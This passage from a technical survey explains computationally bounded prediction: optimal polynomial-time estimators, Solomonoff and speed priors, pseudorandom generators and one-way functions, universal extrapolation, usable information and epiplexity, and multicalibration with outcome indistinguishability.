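Levin's universal search depends on being able to check a proposed answer. Anyone can confirm a proposed factor of 7614829 by division, but no similar check exists for the claim that a number is prime with probability 0.24. Kosoy replaces the check with a test on sample questions. Marcus Hutter also extended universal search. His version covers all well-defined problems and spends part of its time searching for proofs that a program is correct and runs within a certain time. It needs a provably correct program, whereas an optimal estimator only has to match the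 accuracy of its competitors.

Other researchers have applied universal search to learning from examples. *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers* (2008) evaluates all computable rules in parallel, and cites an earlier algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron that runs all learning algorithms in parallel. The paper also proves that no computable learner can learn all computable rules with a limit on the number of examples that holds for every distribution. Kosoy's estimator has such a limit because, at each budget, it has to compete only with programs of at most l bits.

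In *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, Nakkiran (2021) constructs a learner whose error, as data grows, falls as fast as that of any learner that runs within a chosen time limit, such as one proportional to n² steps for n examples. The universal learner exceeds this limit only by a factor polynomial in log n, but Nakkiran considers it only of theoretical interest.

### Problems without an optimal estimator

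Some problems have no optimal estimator if advice is forbidden. For example, suppose every question of size J has the same answer, which is 1 if the J-th program halts and 0 otherwise. One bit of advice for each J would give a perfect estimator.

An optimal estimator without advice would have to match both the estimator that always outputs 0 and the one that always outputs 1. At each size, one of these two is exactly right, so the optimal estimator's error would have to be small at every size. Rounding its outputs would then solve the halting problem for all but finitely many programs, which no algorithm can do.

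Kosoy shows that an estimator that is optimal without advice is also optimal against competitors with a constant amount of advice, because such a competitor only switches among finitely many algorithms that use no advice. If the answer is always 0 or 1 and depends only on the input size, one bit of advice is enough to store it, so every optimal estimator must be perfect. If no fast algorithm can compute such an answer without advice, then no optimal estimator exists without advice.

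The lenient error condition complicates this argument, because an optimal estimator may fail at any particular budget. Kosoy therefore chooses the budget at random, up to a quasi-polynomial limit, picking budget k with probability proportional to 1/(k log k). The error condition uses the same weights, so an estimator that meets it is usually right at a budget chosen this way. If the limit is high enough, rounding the estimator's answer gives the correct result with probability at least 2/3. Therefore, if no randomized algorithm can find the answer in quasi-polynomial time, no optimal estimator exists without advice.

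A unary language is a yes-or-no problem about a number J that is written as a row of J strokes, so running time is measured against J itself, not its number of digits. The halting problem provides a unary language that no algorithm can decide, so the negative result needs no unproven assumption in that case. Applying the result to NP problems requires assuming that NP contains a unary language that randomized algorithms can't decide in quasi-polynomial time, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

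These examples depend more on the ban on advice than on any difficulty in estimating. At each size, the estimator needs to find only one bit, and a competitor can have the right bit by chance.

### Translating one problem into another

Complexity theorists often use reductions to carry results from one problem to another. A reduction quickly translates each question of problem A into a question of problem B with the same answer, so any fast algorithm for B can also be used to solve A quickly. In average-case theory, the translation must also not turn common questions into rare ones.

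Such a translation from A to B doesn't always turn an optimal estimator for B into an optimal one for A. For example, let B be the hard-core problem, where the estimator is given only g(x) and r, and let A be the problem of predicting the same bit from x and r. Computing g translates A into B, and the answers and frequencies match exactly. The constant 1/2 is optimal for B, but it has a squared error of 1/4 on A, even though a fast algorithm can compute the answer to A without error.

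The translation destroyed information that a fast algorithm could have used. Kosoy therefore requires reductions to be pseudo-invertible. Given a translated question y, a fast algorithm must be able to generate random questions of problem A that translate to y, with approximately the right frequencies. In the hard-core example, this would mean recovering x from g(x), which no fast algorithm can do.

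With this requirement, an optimal estimator for B gives one for A. Suppose a fast test could find a systematic error in the translated estimates for A. Then, given a question y of problem B, one could generate a matching question of problem A and run the test on it. The answer and the estimate depend only on y, so the generated question works as well as the original. This procedure would be a fast test that finds the same error in B, which contradicts the optimality of the estimator for B. The frequencies need not match exactly, as long as a fast algorithm can compute bounded weights that correct the difference.

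### The complete problem and constant advice

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Kosoy constructs a complete problem for SampNP, the class of NP problems whose questions a fast algorithm can generate. The algorithm doesn't have to supply the answers. For instance, it can quickly write down a random logical formula without knowing whether any assignment satisfies it.

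A question in the complete problem contains a time limit k, two random strings and a string x. One random string serves as a program that generates questions, and x is its output after k steps. The other serves as a program that checks proofs. The answer is 1 if some k-bit proof makes the checker accept x within k steps, and 0 otherwise.

This complete problem contains every problem in SampNP. If a problem has a 100-bit generator and a 100-bit checker, two random strings begin with these programs with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁰. An estimator that is optimal for the complete problem must also be optimal on that share of it, with the permitted error multiplied by about 10⁶⁰. This factor is constant, so it does not affect asymptotic optimality. The reduction is pseudo-invertible because anyone can read x directly from the translated question.

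If the complete problem has an optimal estimator, then so does every problem in SampNP, under suitable conditions on the resources and permitted errors. The first existence theorem guarantees an optimal estimator that uses logarithmic advice. The sampling theorem doesn't apply, because generating a question is not enough to learn its answer. Kosoy concludes that an optimal estimator is unlikely to exist without advice, since the negative result rules it out if NP contains a sufficiently hard unary language.

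Kosoy and Appel leave open what happens with constant advice. The earlier argument no longer works, because constant advice can store an answer that depends only on the size. In Heuristica, Impagliazzo's world where NP problems are easy on average, the complete problem would have a perfect estimator if "easy" is defined to match the error condition. If there is no perfect estimator, an optimal one may or may not exist, and this distinction would divide the remaining possible worlds in a new way. Kosoy and Appel suspect that a more natural version of the question would not involve advice. No later work seems to have settled either version.

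## Predicting every efficiently generated sequence

Kosoy's estimators handle separate questions, but many predictors work on one growing sequence, such as words, prices or measurements, and must give a probability for the next symbol based on everything before it. A predictor that knows the program generating the sequence can, in principle, calculate the Bayes-optimal probability, while any other predictor has to learn the program as it goes. Can a single polynomial-time predictor nearly match the Bayes-optimal prediction on every sequence that an efficient program generates?

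### Solomonoff's predictor

With unlimited time, one predictor does this for every computable source. Ray Solomonoff described it in 1964. Feed coin flips to a universal computer as its program, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. This is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs p that print x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. After seeing x, Solomonoff's predictor gives the next bit a probability M(x1)/M(x) of being 1.

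A source with an s-bit program has a weight of at least 2⁻ˢ in this mixture, so M(x) is at least 2⁻ˢ times the true probability of x. The predictor's expected logarithmic loss therefore exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most s bits in total, however long the sequence is. By a standard inequality, the total excess squared error is at most (ln 2/2) × s, or about 0.35s. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the excess is at most about 350 over the whole sequence, which is negligible per bit if the sequence is a billion bits long.

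M is uncomputable because no algorithm can determine in general whether a program that has not yet printed x ever will. No computable predictor can replace M either. Given any computable predictor, a short program can run it and always print the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The program's output is a computable sequence on which the predictor has a squared error of at least 1/4 at every bit.

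### Penalizing slow programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable substitute in 2002, the speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general bounds on how well such priors predict. Their own variant is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs a program as much weight as one extra bit of length. A program that needs n³ steps to print n bits thus loses a factor of n³, which adds 3 log₂ n bits to the predictor's loss.

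The excess logarithmic loss therefore grows only in proportion to log n if a polynomial-time algorithm can calculate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor. If a polynomial-time program prints the sequence without using random bits, the number of wrong predictions also grows only in proportion to log n. Schmidhuber's original prior penalizes program length twice as heavily. It has the same guarantee for sequences generated without randomness, but Filan and colleagues suspect that the guarantee fails for random ones.

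The known algorithm for computing Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time in the length of x, and the one for the variant takes doubly exponential time. On sequences that a polynomial-time program p prints, Schmidhuber's prior can be computed in polynomial time, but the time bound contains a factor of 2^(2|p|), which is about 10³⁰ for a 50-bit program.

Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation, by the same argument as before. If either had one, a polynomial-time program could use it to print the less likely bit each time, and the predictor would be wrong on every bit instead of about log n times. More generally, no polynomial-time predictor succeeds on all sequences that polynomial-time programs print. This result needs no unproven assumption, but it requires that the program that prints the sequence be allowed to run longer than the predictor.

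A fairer version of the question gives the source t steps and the predictor any amount of time polynomial in t and in the length of the source's program. The opponent that runs the predictor would then exceed its own time limit. Filan and colleagues cite a positive result from 1989 by Vladimir Vovk. It covers sources whose probabilities a program can calculate within a fixed polynomial time limit while reading only logarithmically many bits of its code. One polynomial-time predictor works for all of these sources because, as in Kosoy's search over programs, there are only polynomially many short programs to consider.

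### A generator with a 128-bit seed

The situation is different for longer programs and for sources that are easy to run but whose probabilities are hard to calculate. A pseudorandom generator is both. It stretches a short random seed into a long output, and no polynomial-time test returns 1 on that output noticeably more or less often than on coin flips. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the predictor knows the generator's program but not the seed.

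A predictor with unlimited time can list all 2¹²⁸ seeds and cross out those that don't fit the output so far. Each bit removes about half of the remaining seeds. After 150 bits, the expected number of wrong seeds left is 2¹²⁸/2¹⁵⁰, or about one in four million, as long as outputs from different seeds agree no more often than random strings would. By then the predictor has almost surely identified the seed and makes no further errors. Its squared error adds up to about 32, nearly all of it from the first 128 bits.

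A polynomial-time predictor stays near 0.25 per bit, which adds up to 250,000 over a million bits. It has more than enough data to determine the seed, but no fast way to find it. A machine testing 10¹⁸ seeds per second would take more than ten trillion years to try them all.

The theorems behind this example are asymptotic, like Kosoy's. They concern generators whose seed length k can grow and predictors whose running time is polynomial in k.

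### Unpredictable means pseudorandom

Pseudorandom generators are defined in terms of tests, but Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that they can equally be defined in terms of prediction. A generator passes every polynomial-time test exactly when no polynomial-time algorithm can guess its next bit with probability noticeably above 1/2.

One direction has a short proof. If an algorithm can guess bit i of the generator's output from the earlier bits, a test can run it and return 1 when the guess is right. The test returns 1 exactly half the time on coin flips and more often on the generator's output.

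For the other direction, suppose a test returns 1 with probability δ higher on the generator's n-bit output than on coin flips. The following procedure turns the test into a predictor.

1. Consider strings whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are coin flips. As i goes from 0 to n, coin flips gradually become the generator's output.
2. The probability that the test returns 1 rises by δ in total, so it rises by δ/n on average each time i increases by one.
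3. To guess bit i, take the i − 1 bits already seen, add a random bit b, fill the rest with coin flips and run the test.
4. Guess b if the test returns 1, and the opposite bit otherwise.

For a randomly chosen position, the guess is right with probability 1/2 + δ/n. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, that is 50.01%. The advantage δ/n is small, but it is non-negligible whenever δ is non-negligible.

As with the hard-core bit, an estimator with squared error noticeably below 1/4 could be turned into a successful guesser. The constant 1/2 is therefore an optimal polynomial-time estimator for the next bit of any pseudorandom generator.

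Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby showed how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. So if one-way functions exist, there is a single efficient source on which every polynomial-time predictor has an expected squared error of at least 1/4 minus a negligible amount at every position. The expectation is over random seeds. For any one seed, some predictor does well because its code contains that seed.

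The assumption also limits learning from labeled examples. One-way functions yield pseudorandom functions, whose values look like coin flips to anyone without the key. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* explains that, as a result, no efficient learner can learn every function that a polynomial-size circuit computes, even if the learner chooses its own examples.

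### Prediction without one-way functions

If one-way functions don't exist, efficient prediction is possible in the average case. Impagliazzo and Levin proposed the method, universal extrapolation, in 1990. According to Hirahara and Nanashima, who later worked out the formal statements, Impagliazzo and Levin gave only the main ideas for learning. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives a modern definition of universal extrapolation.

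Let M be a polynomial-time algorithm that turns random bits r into an output M(r), and let p be a polynomial. Extrapolation is possible if, for every M and p, there is a polynomial-time algorithm N, with advice, that receives only the output and returns random bits that could have produced it. For infinitely many sizes n, the probability of any event must differ by at most 1/p(n) between the pairs (N(M(r)), M(r)) and (r, M(r)). Impagliazzo and Levin proved that extrapolation is possible if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

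To predict a known source, let M(r) be the first i bits it produces from random bits r. Given the history, N returns random bits that could have produced it, in the right proportions. Running the source on those bits and reading bit i + 1 gives a sample from nearly the Bayes-optimal prediction. Averaging a thousand such samples estimates the probability that the next bit is 1, with a typical sampling error of at most 0.016. For the 128-bit generator, N would return the seed.

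This guarantee is weaker than Solomonoff's in two ways. It holds on average over the histories the source produces, so predictions after rare histories may be badly wrong. It also holds only for infinitely many sizes. This is because a function is not one-way if some fast algorithm inverts it at infinitely many sizes, and that algorithm may fail at all the others. A guarantee for every large size requires the stronger assumption that every candidate function has an inverter that works at every large size.

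In 2006 Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum studied sources with a secret internal state that changes after each output. The learner has the source's program and the procedure that draws its initial state, but not the state itself. They showed that efficient algorithms can learn all such sources if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) combines extrapolation with Solomonoff's theory. It extrapolates from a source that picks a random program, with shorter ones more likely, and runs it for t steps. This gives a time-limited version of M that doesn't require knowing the true program. But an s-bit program accounts for only about 2⁻ˢ of this mixture, so if the average error over the mixture is 1/p(n), the error on that program could be as large as 2ˢ/p(n). The guarantee therefore covers an individual program only if s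 is at most logarithmic in n.

For longer programs, the guarantee has to be an average over sources too. Some efficient algorithm draws the source, and the predictor has to do well on most of the sources drawn. The predictor doesn't need to be given that algorithm, because a fixed algorithm has constant length and so constant weight in the mixture.

Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a world in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. Theorists considered it the worst of his possible worlds, since it has neither fast algorithms for NP problems nor cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima call it a wonderland for machine learning.

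A guarantee for every individual source needs a stronger assumption. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima construct a predictor for any unknown randomized program that runs in t steps. The predictor runs in time polynomial in t. They assume that there are fast algorithms for time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. They point out in an earlier version of the paper that this assumption holds if NP is easy on average. The predictor splits the history into two parts and uses the first as advice for extrapolating the second, which lets it avoid certain strings on which every average-case algorithm fails.

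All these results concern computing time, because the amount of data is never the difficulty. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa, 2026) restates Solomonoff's bound for a randomly chosen round. If the total number of rounds is on the order of s/(ε²δ), the prediction is within ε of the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ over the round and the history. For binary sequences, the bound on total squared error gives 0.35s/(ε²δ) rounds, or about 350,000 for a 1,000-bit program with ε = δ = 0.1. The paper also proves a matching lower bound and shows that the same number of rounds suffices for quantum sources. The existence of one-way puzzles, a quantum counterpart of one-way functions, would rule out efficient learners for quantum sources.

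Most theorists believe that one-way functions exist, so they should also expect universal efficient prediction to be impossible. Proving this impossibility would be very hard, because a proof that such prediction fails even on average would also prove that one-way functions exist. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) gives another equivalent condition for extrapolation to be infeasible, namely that every fast algorithm for time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity fails on a small but noticeable share of random strings.

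### Sources with a short memory

Fast predictors fail on the generator's output even though the generator has only 128 bits of hidden information. Sources with much less memory are easier to predict. In *Prediction with a Short Memory*, Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) measure a source's memory by the mutual information I between its past and its future, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. They prove that a predictor that sees only the last ℓ symbols can keep its average excess logarithmic loss to at most I/ℓ.

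To see why, suppose a predictor discards the entire past and then reads ℓ new symbols. The discarded past contains at most I bits of information about those symbols, so discarding it adds at most I bits of prediction loss over the ℓ steps, or an average of I/ℓ per step. A predictor that always uses the last ℓ symbols does at least as well. This holds even for sources where an ideal predictor would need exponentially more than I bits to store the relevant past.

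A hidden Markov model moves at random among n hidden states and emits a symbol that depends on the current state. Its past output can reveal at most log n bits about its future output, so a window of (log n)/ε symbols is enough for an average excess loss of ε. With 1,024 states and ε = 0.1 bits, that is 100 symbols. This bound holds even when the model has very long-range patterns. For example, if it repeats a fixed random string of 1,024 bits forever, the last 20 bits almost always reveal the current position in the string.

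The predictor simply looks up earlier occurrences of the current window and reports how often each symbol came next. With an alphabet of d symbols, it needs about d^((log n)/ε) observations, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For fixed d and ε, this is polynomial in n, but the degree of the polynomial grows as 1/ε. For the binary model with 1,024 states, d^((log n)/ε) is 2¹⁰⁰. The 128-bit generator would need at least 2¹²⁸ hidden states, so this method cannot feasibly predict its output.

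Without a time limit, the number of observations needed for any fixed error is at most proportional to n² + nd, or roughly a million in the example. Sharan and colleagues argue that fast algorithms need more. For large alphabets, they show that if certain random constraint problems are hard to refute, then every algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d needs d^(c(log n)/ε) observations for some constant c. For small alphabets, they derive a similar but slightly weaker bound by assuming that noisy parities are hard to learn. Even without a time limit, no predictor restricted to a window much shorter than (log n)/ε can reach an error of ε on every such model.

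The guarantee covers only average error, which Sharan and colleagues consider a drawback. A predictor of English can achieve low average error by guessing common words and still predict badly in the few places where the meaning depends on something many pages earlier.

### Information that a fast observer can use

The generator's million-bit output has a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits, because the seed determines all of it. Shannon entropy is the expected logarithmic loss of the best possible predictor. A polynomial-time predictor has an expected loss of about a million bits on the same output. Cryptographers have several measures that give this larger number. Under the definition of Håstad and his coauthors, a source has a pseudoentropy of at least m bits if there is a source with a Shannon entropy of m bits that no fast test can distinguish from it. Yao's definition is instead based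 on how far a fast algorithm can compress the output if another fast algorithm must be able to restore it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how much a clue X helps a limited observer to predict Y. The observer may use only predictors from a family V, which might contain all linear models or all polynomial-time algorithms. The family must allow the observer to ignore X. Then H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected logarithmic loss of any predictor in V that sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The usable information is

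I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only predictors that output a bell curve with variance 1/2, the loss is the squared error plus a constant. So an optimal polynomial-time estimator is roughly a predictor that attains H_V(Y|X) when V is limited to polynomial time.

Processing data can't increase its Shannon information, but it can increase its usable information. Let X be two random bits, and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. An observer limited to logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, can do no better than assign each value of Y a probability of 1/2, because neither bit alone helps predict Y. So X contains no usable information about Y for this observer. If someone first replaces X with a single bit that records whether the two differ, the observer can predict Y perfectly, and the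 usable information is one bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting an intercepted message, which leaves its Shannon information unchanged but makes it useful to a reader.

Usable information also depends on direction. For a one-way function h, x is very useful for predicting h(x), but h(x) is nearly useless for finding x. If the family V isn't too complex, a moderate sample is enough to estimate usable information with guaranteed accuracy. This is difficult for Shannon information in high dimensions.

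### Epiplexity

A million coin flips and a million bits of difficult but learnable text can cost a limited predictor the same number of bits, although only the text has anything to teach. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate these two components. They consider all programs P that can both generate samples and calculate probabilities within T steps, and choose the one that minimizes

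|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

This is the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. When this sum is minimized, the program's length is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with T steps can extract, and the expected number of bits is the time-bounded entropy.

Coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program describes their distribution. Finzi and colleagues prove that the n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator is nearly the same for polynomial-time observers, with time-bounded entropy close to n bits and epiplexity close to a constant. This fits the fact that the best fast predictor learns nothing and always answers 1/2.

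No one can search all programs, so the experiments use neural networks. One estimate is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. If the loss starts 5 bits per token above its final value and falls in a straight line over a million tokens, the area is 2.5 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't rigorous. A second method encodes the network explicitly by training it on samples from another network. It is 2 to 10 times slower and usually gives values several times smaller, but the two methods produced similar rankings of the paper's datasets.

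The clearest experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbors. Networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

| Rule | Behavior | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | apparently random | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | complex, partly predictable | medium | high |

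The three programs are almost equally short, so the differences come from how hard their results are to predict. More computation can also reduce epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, networks at first learned more patterns as their computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, a network that could work through the intermediate steps did better, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly. The network had probably found the short rule.

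Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. One network was trained on chess games with the moves followed by the final position, and another on games with the final position first. The second order is harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, both networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the second was much better at judging which side was ahead. Among datasets of five billion tokens, web text had the most epiplexity, chess games came next and small images had the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail.

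Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text transfers to other tasks better than training on images. The ranking is consistent with that explanation, but a few datasets and one pair of chess orderings are weak evidence for a general rule. Epiplexity counts all structure equally, and they stress that a high value doesn't guarantee the structure is useful for a particular task.

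Published criticism is still mild. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) objects that epiplexity measures what an observer could extract in principle, regardless of how learning proceeds. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that both estimates take too much computation to serve directly as a training signal. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can drop sharply once the observer has the simulator's code.

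The proven lower bound on epiplexity is also far below the measured values. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as log n. For a terabyte of data, log₂ n is about 43 bits, whereas the measure is meant to account for the megabytes of structure in a trained network.

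## Forecasts that pass every fast test

An optimal estimator has to match every fast competitor, which is usually impossible to prove. A weaker requirement is that the forecast have no errors that a class of efficient tests, fixed in advance, can find. Much of the work on this idea began as research on fairness, motivated by the concern that a predictor may treat some recognizable group badly.

### Accuracy on every recognizable group

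*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lender that predicts who will repay a loan. Suppose the members of some community repay less often than other people. An algorithm could give all of them the community's average probability of repayment. This forecast is calibrated on the community as a whole, but it is unfair to the members who would almost certainly repay. The paper therefore requires accuracy on every group that a given class of fast programs can recognize, such as every group defined by four attributes, even when the groups overlap.

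Let p(x) be the forecast for a person x, and let p*(x) be the true probability given all the information available to the algorithm.

- A forecast is multiaccurate if, in every group, the average of p is within α of the average of p*.
- A forecast is multicalibrated if it is calibrated in every group. Among the members who receive the forecast v, the average of p* must be within α of v. The definition allows exceptions for up to a share α of each group.

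Multiaccuracy is the weaker condition. If everyone in a group has a true probability of 1/2, a predictor that answers 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest is right on average but badly calibrated.

Forecasts are tested only on groups that can be recognized in advance. Suppose a city has a forecast of 80% rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The two sunny days don't count against the forecasts, because nobody could have picked them out beforehand.

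### Telling real outcomes from invented ones

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) replaces the groups with tests for detecting invented data. A test receives a random person x and an outcome, which is either the real one or the result of a coin flip that gives 1 with probability p(x). The forecast p is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in the class, the probability that the test returns 1 differs by at most ε between the two cases.

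The condition becomes stricter as the tests gain access to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a medical board that audits a program that predicts five-year survival.

1. With no access, the board receives only patients' files and outcomes.
2. With sample access, it also receives the forecast for each of these patients.
3. With oracle access, it can ask for the program's forecast for any other patient.
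4. With code access, it can read the program itself.

Passing every fast test that has no access to the forecasts is essentially equivalent to multiaccuracy, and passing every fast test with sample access is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. Each group defines a test that returns 1 when x belongs to the group and the outcome is 1. The test's probabilities of returning 1 on real and invented data differ by the average forecast error in the group times the group's share of the population.

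A forecast can pass every fast test and still be far from the truth. For example, the question fully determines the hard-core bit, yet a constant forecast of 1/2 passes every fast test. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their results make it possible to learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect.

### Correcting a forecast until it passes

A simple algorithm produces such forecasts. Let f(x) be the outcome, 0 or 1, let p(x) be the forecast, and let each test T return a number between −1 and 1. The correlation of T with the forecast's error is c = E[(f − p) × T]. Suppose the class of tests also contains the negative of each test, so we only need to look for positive correlations.

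1. Start with the forecast p = 1/2 for every question.
2. Look for a test T whose correlation c is at least α.
3. If there is one, replace p with p + αT, move any forecast outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end, and go back to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

Each correction reduces the squared error by at least α². By the same expansion as for optimal estimators, adding αT to the forecast changes the error by α²E[T²] − 2αc, which is at most −α² because c is at least α and T² is at most 1. Moving a forecast back into range brings it closer to both possible outcomes, so this step never increases the error. The algorithm starts from the constant 1/2, which has a squared error of 1/4 on yes-or-no outcomes, and the error can't fall below 0. It therefore makes at most 1/(4α²) corrections, which is 25 for α = 0.1. This limit doesn't depend on the number of tests or on how complicated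 f is.

In the model with twelve numbers, suppose there are two tests, one that returns 1 for odd numbers and −1 for even ones, and its negative. If the forecast that x is prime is always 1/2, its error has a correlation of 0.25 with the first test. One correction changes the forecasts to 0.6 for odd numbers and 0.4 for even ones, which lowers the correlation to 0.15. Another changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, which lowers it to 0.05. This is below α = 0.1, so the algorithm stops. The squared error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.19, close to the 0.18 of the best rule based on parity. The forecast for even numbers is still 0.13 too high, but neither test detects this at α = 0.1.

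Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit the method for multiaccuracy to Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan, who published it in 2009. For multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues correct only the members of a group whose current forecasts are close to a given value. The sets to check then depend on earlier corrections, and therefore on data the learner has already used, so the learner can easily mistake accidents of the sample for real errors. To prevent this, the learner submits its average forecast for a set and receives a slightly noisy estimate of the true average only if its own is noticeably wrong.

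The finished forecast is cheap to compute, since it combines at most 25 tests when α = 0.1. In general, Dwork and colleagues show that tests of size s require a predictor of size at most proportional to s/ε² for the first two levels of access. (Size here means the number of elementary operations in a circuit.)

The algorithm can also start from an existing predictor instead of 1/2. The corrections only reduce the squared error, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the final rounding of the forecasts adds less than 6α to the error. Multicalibration therefore reduces accuracy very little, if at all.

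### The cost of finding a failed test

The limit of 25 corrections does not include the time needed to find a failed test in step 2. Checking the tests one by one takes time proportional to their number, which can be enormous even if each test is fast.

Noisy parities show how hard it can be to find a test that a forecast fails. With 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ parity tests, each of which takes at most 100 additions. At a noise rate of 0.1, the constant forecast 1/2 passes every test except the one for the secret subset, which has a correlation of 0.4 with the forecast's error. Four corrections with that test would give the best possible forecasts, 0.9 and 0.1. But finding the test means finding the secret subset, which no known algorithm can do in time polynomial in the number of bits.

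Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove more generally that a fast weak agnostic learner for a class of groups gives a fast algorithm for multicalibration on those groups, and vice versa. A weak agnostic learner is an algorithm that finds a rule noticeably correlated with the labels whenever some rule in a given class has a larger correlation. The rule it finds need not belong to the class, because any correlated rule can be used to correct the forecast. Under cryptographic assumptions, the time needed for multicalibration must in general grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

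Searching for a failed test can also be hard when the tests correspond to practical decisions. Decision calibration requires forecasts to be accurate on average over the cases in which they would lead someone to choose a particular action. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that, if random sparse parity equations are hard to refute, no algorithm can find violations of this condition in time polynomial in k, the number of possible outcomes.

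Even without groups, it can be hard to measure how far a forecast is from being calibrated. Suppose two equally common questions have the answers 0 and 1. Forecasting 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. Forecasting 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second is almost the same, but each forecast value now applies to only one question and misses its answer by 0.499. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) concludes that the classic notion of calibration needs rethinking to make it robust and efficient to compute.

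One robust alternative is the distance from calibration, which measures how much the forecasts would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. In the example it is at most 0.001. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, gives a fast algorithm that computes this distance exactly if all questions are equally common and have definite answers. If either condition fails, the problem is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can still approximate the distance to any fixed accuracy. Qiao also shows that on the order of 1/ε³ samples are necessary and sufficient to ensure that the distance measured on the sample exceeds the true distance by at most ε.

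### Tests that query the predictor

When tests have oracle access to the predictor, forecasts require far more computation. The correction algorithm still works, but each correction now includes a test that queries the current predictor, so the new predictor contains a copy of the old one for every query. If each test makes ten queries, 25 corrections lead to about 10²⁵ nested copies. For tests of size s that make q queries, Dwork and colleagues bound the predictor's size by s × q^O(1/ε²). With code access, the size can grow doubly exponentially in 1/ε².

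Dwork and colleagues give evidence that a predictor needs a lot of computation to pass every fast test when the tests have oracle access to it. They divide the questions into levels, and the answers at each level are the values of a function that is harder to compute than the one below. A test can check an answer quickly by querying the predictor for a few values from the level below. To pass all the fast tests, the predictor must therefore compute each function in turn, up to one that is far too hard for the tests to compute themselves. The argument assumes that no algorithm counts the cliques of k vertices in a graph much faster than the known methods, whose running time has an exponent proportional to k.

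This also means an auditor who can query a predictor can run much stronger tests than one who sees only past forecasts, even with the same computing time. Dwork and colleagues use the result to argue that anyone who audits a risk-prediction program for the courts should at least be able to query it.

### When forecaster and tests have equal resources

Kosoy's orthogonality condition closely resembles sample access, because its tests also receive the question and the estimate. The two differ mainly in the class of tests they use. The comparison that follows is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem.

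When the class of tests is fixed, the forecaster may use more computation than any test in it. The correction algorithm uses about 1/(4α²) times as much. Kosoy allows every polynomial-time test, including those much slower than the estimator. An estimator corrected against all tests that take k³ steps can still fail a test that takes k⁴.

Any estimator that meets the stricter condition is optimal, but an estimator can pass a narrow class of tests without being optimal. For example, an estimator that gives every seven-digit number a 6.5% chance of being prime passes a test that checks only the overall share of primes.

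*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that every yes-or-no function, even a randomized one, has a supersimulator. This is a polynomial-size predictor whose outcomes even tests polynomially larger than the predictor can't distinguish from real ones with more than a fixed advantage.

The counting argument behind Kosoy's error condition also shows how a forecast can pass nearly every fast test. For α = 0.1, consider predictors of size s, s³, s⁹ and so on. The best squared error can fall by 0.01 or more at most 25 times, so at some size, moving to the next size lowers it by less than 0.01. The best predictor of that size must pass nearly every test that would fit into the next size, because a failed test would give a correction that lowers the error by at least 0.01.

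The size that works depends on the function, so Dwork and Tankala avoid the known lower bounds for predictors that must resist tests of a size fixed in advance. The guarantee is of theoretical interest only, because the predictor's size in this argument could be s raised to the power 3²⁵, an exponent of about 847 billion. The argument proves that a suitable predictor exists but does not show how to find it.

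### Passing a test without knowledge

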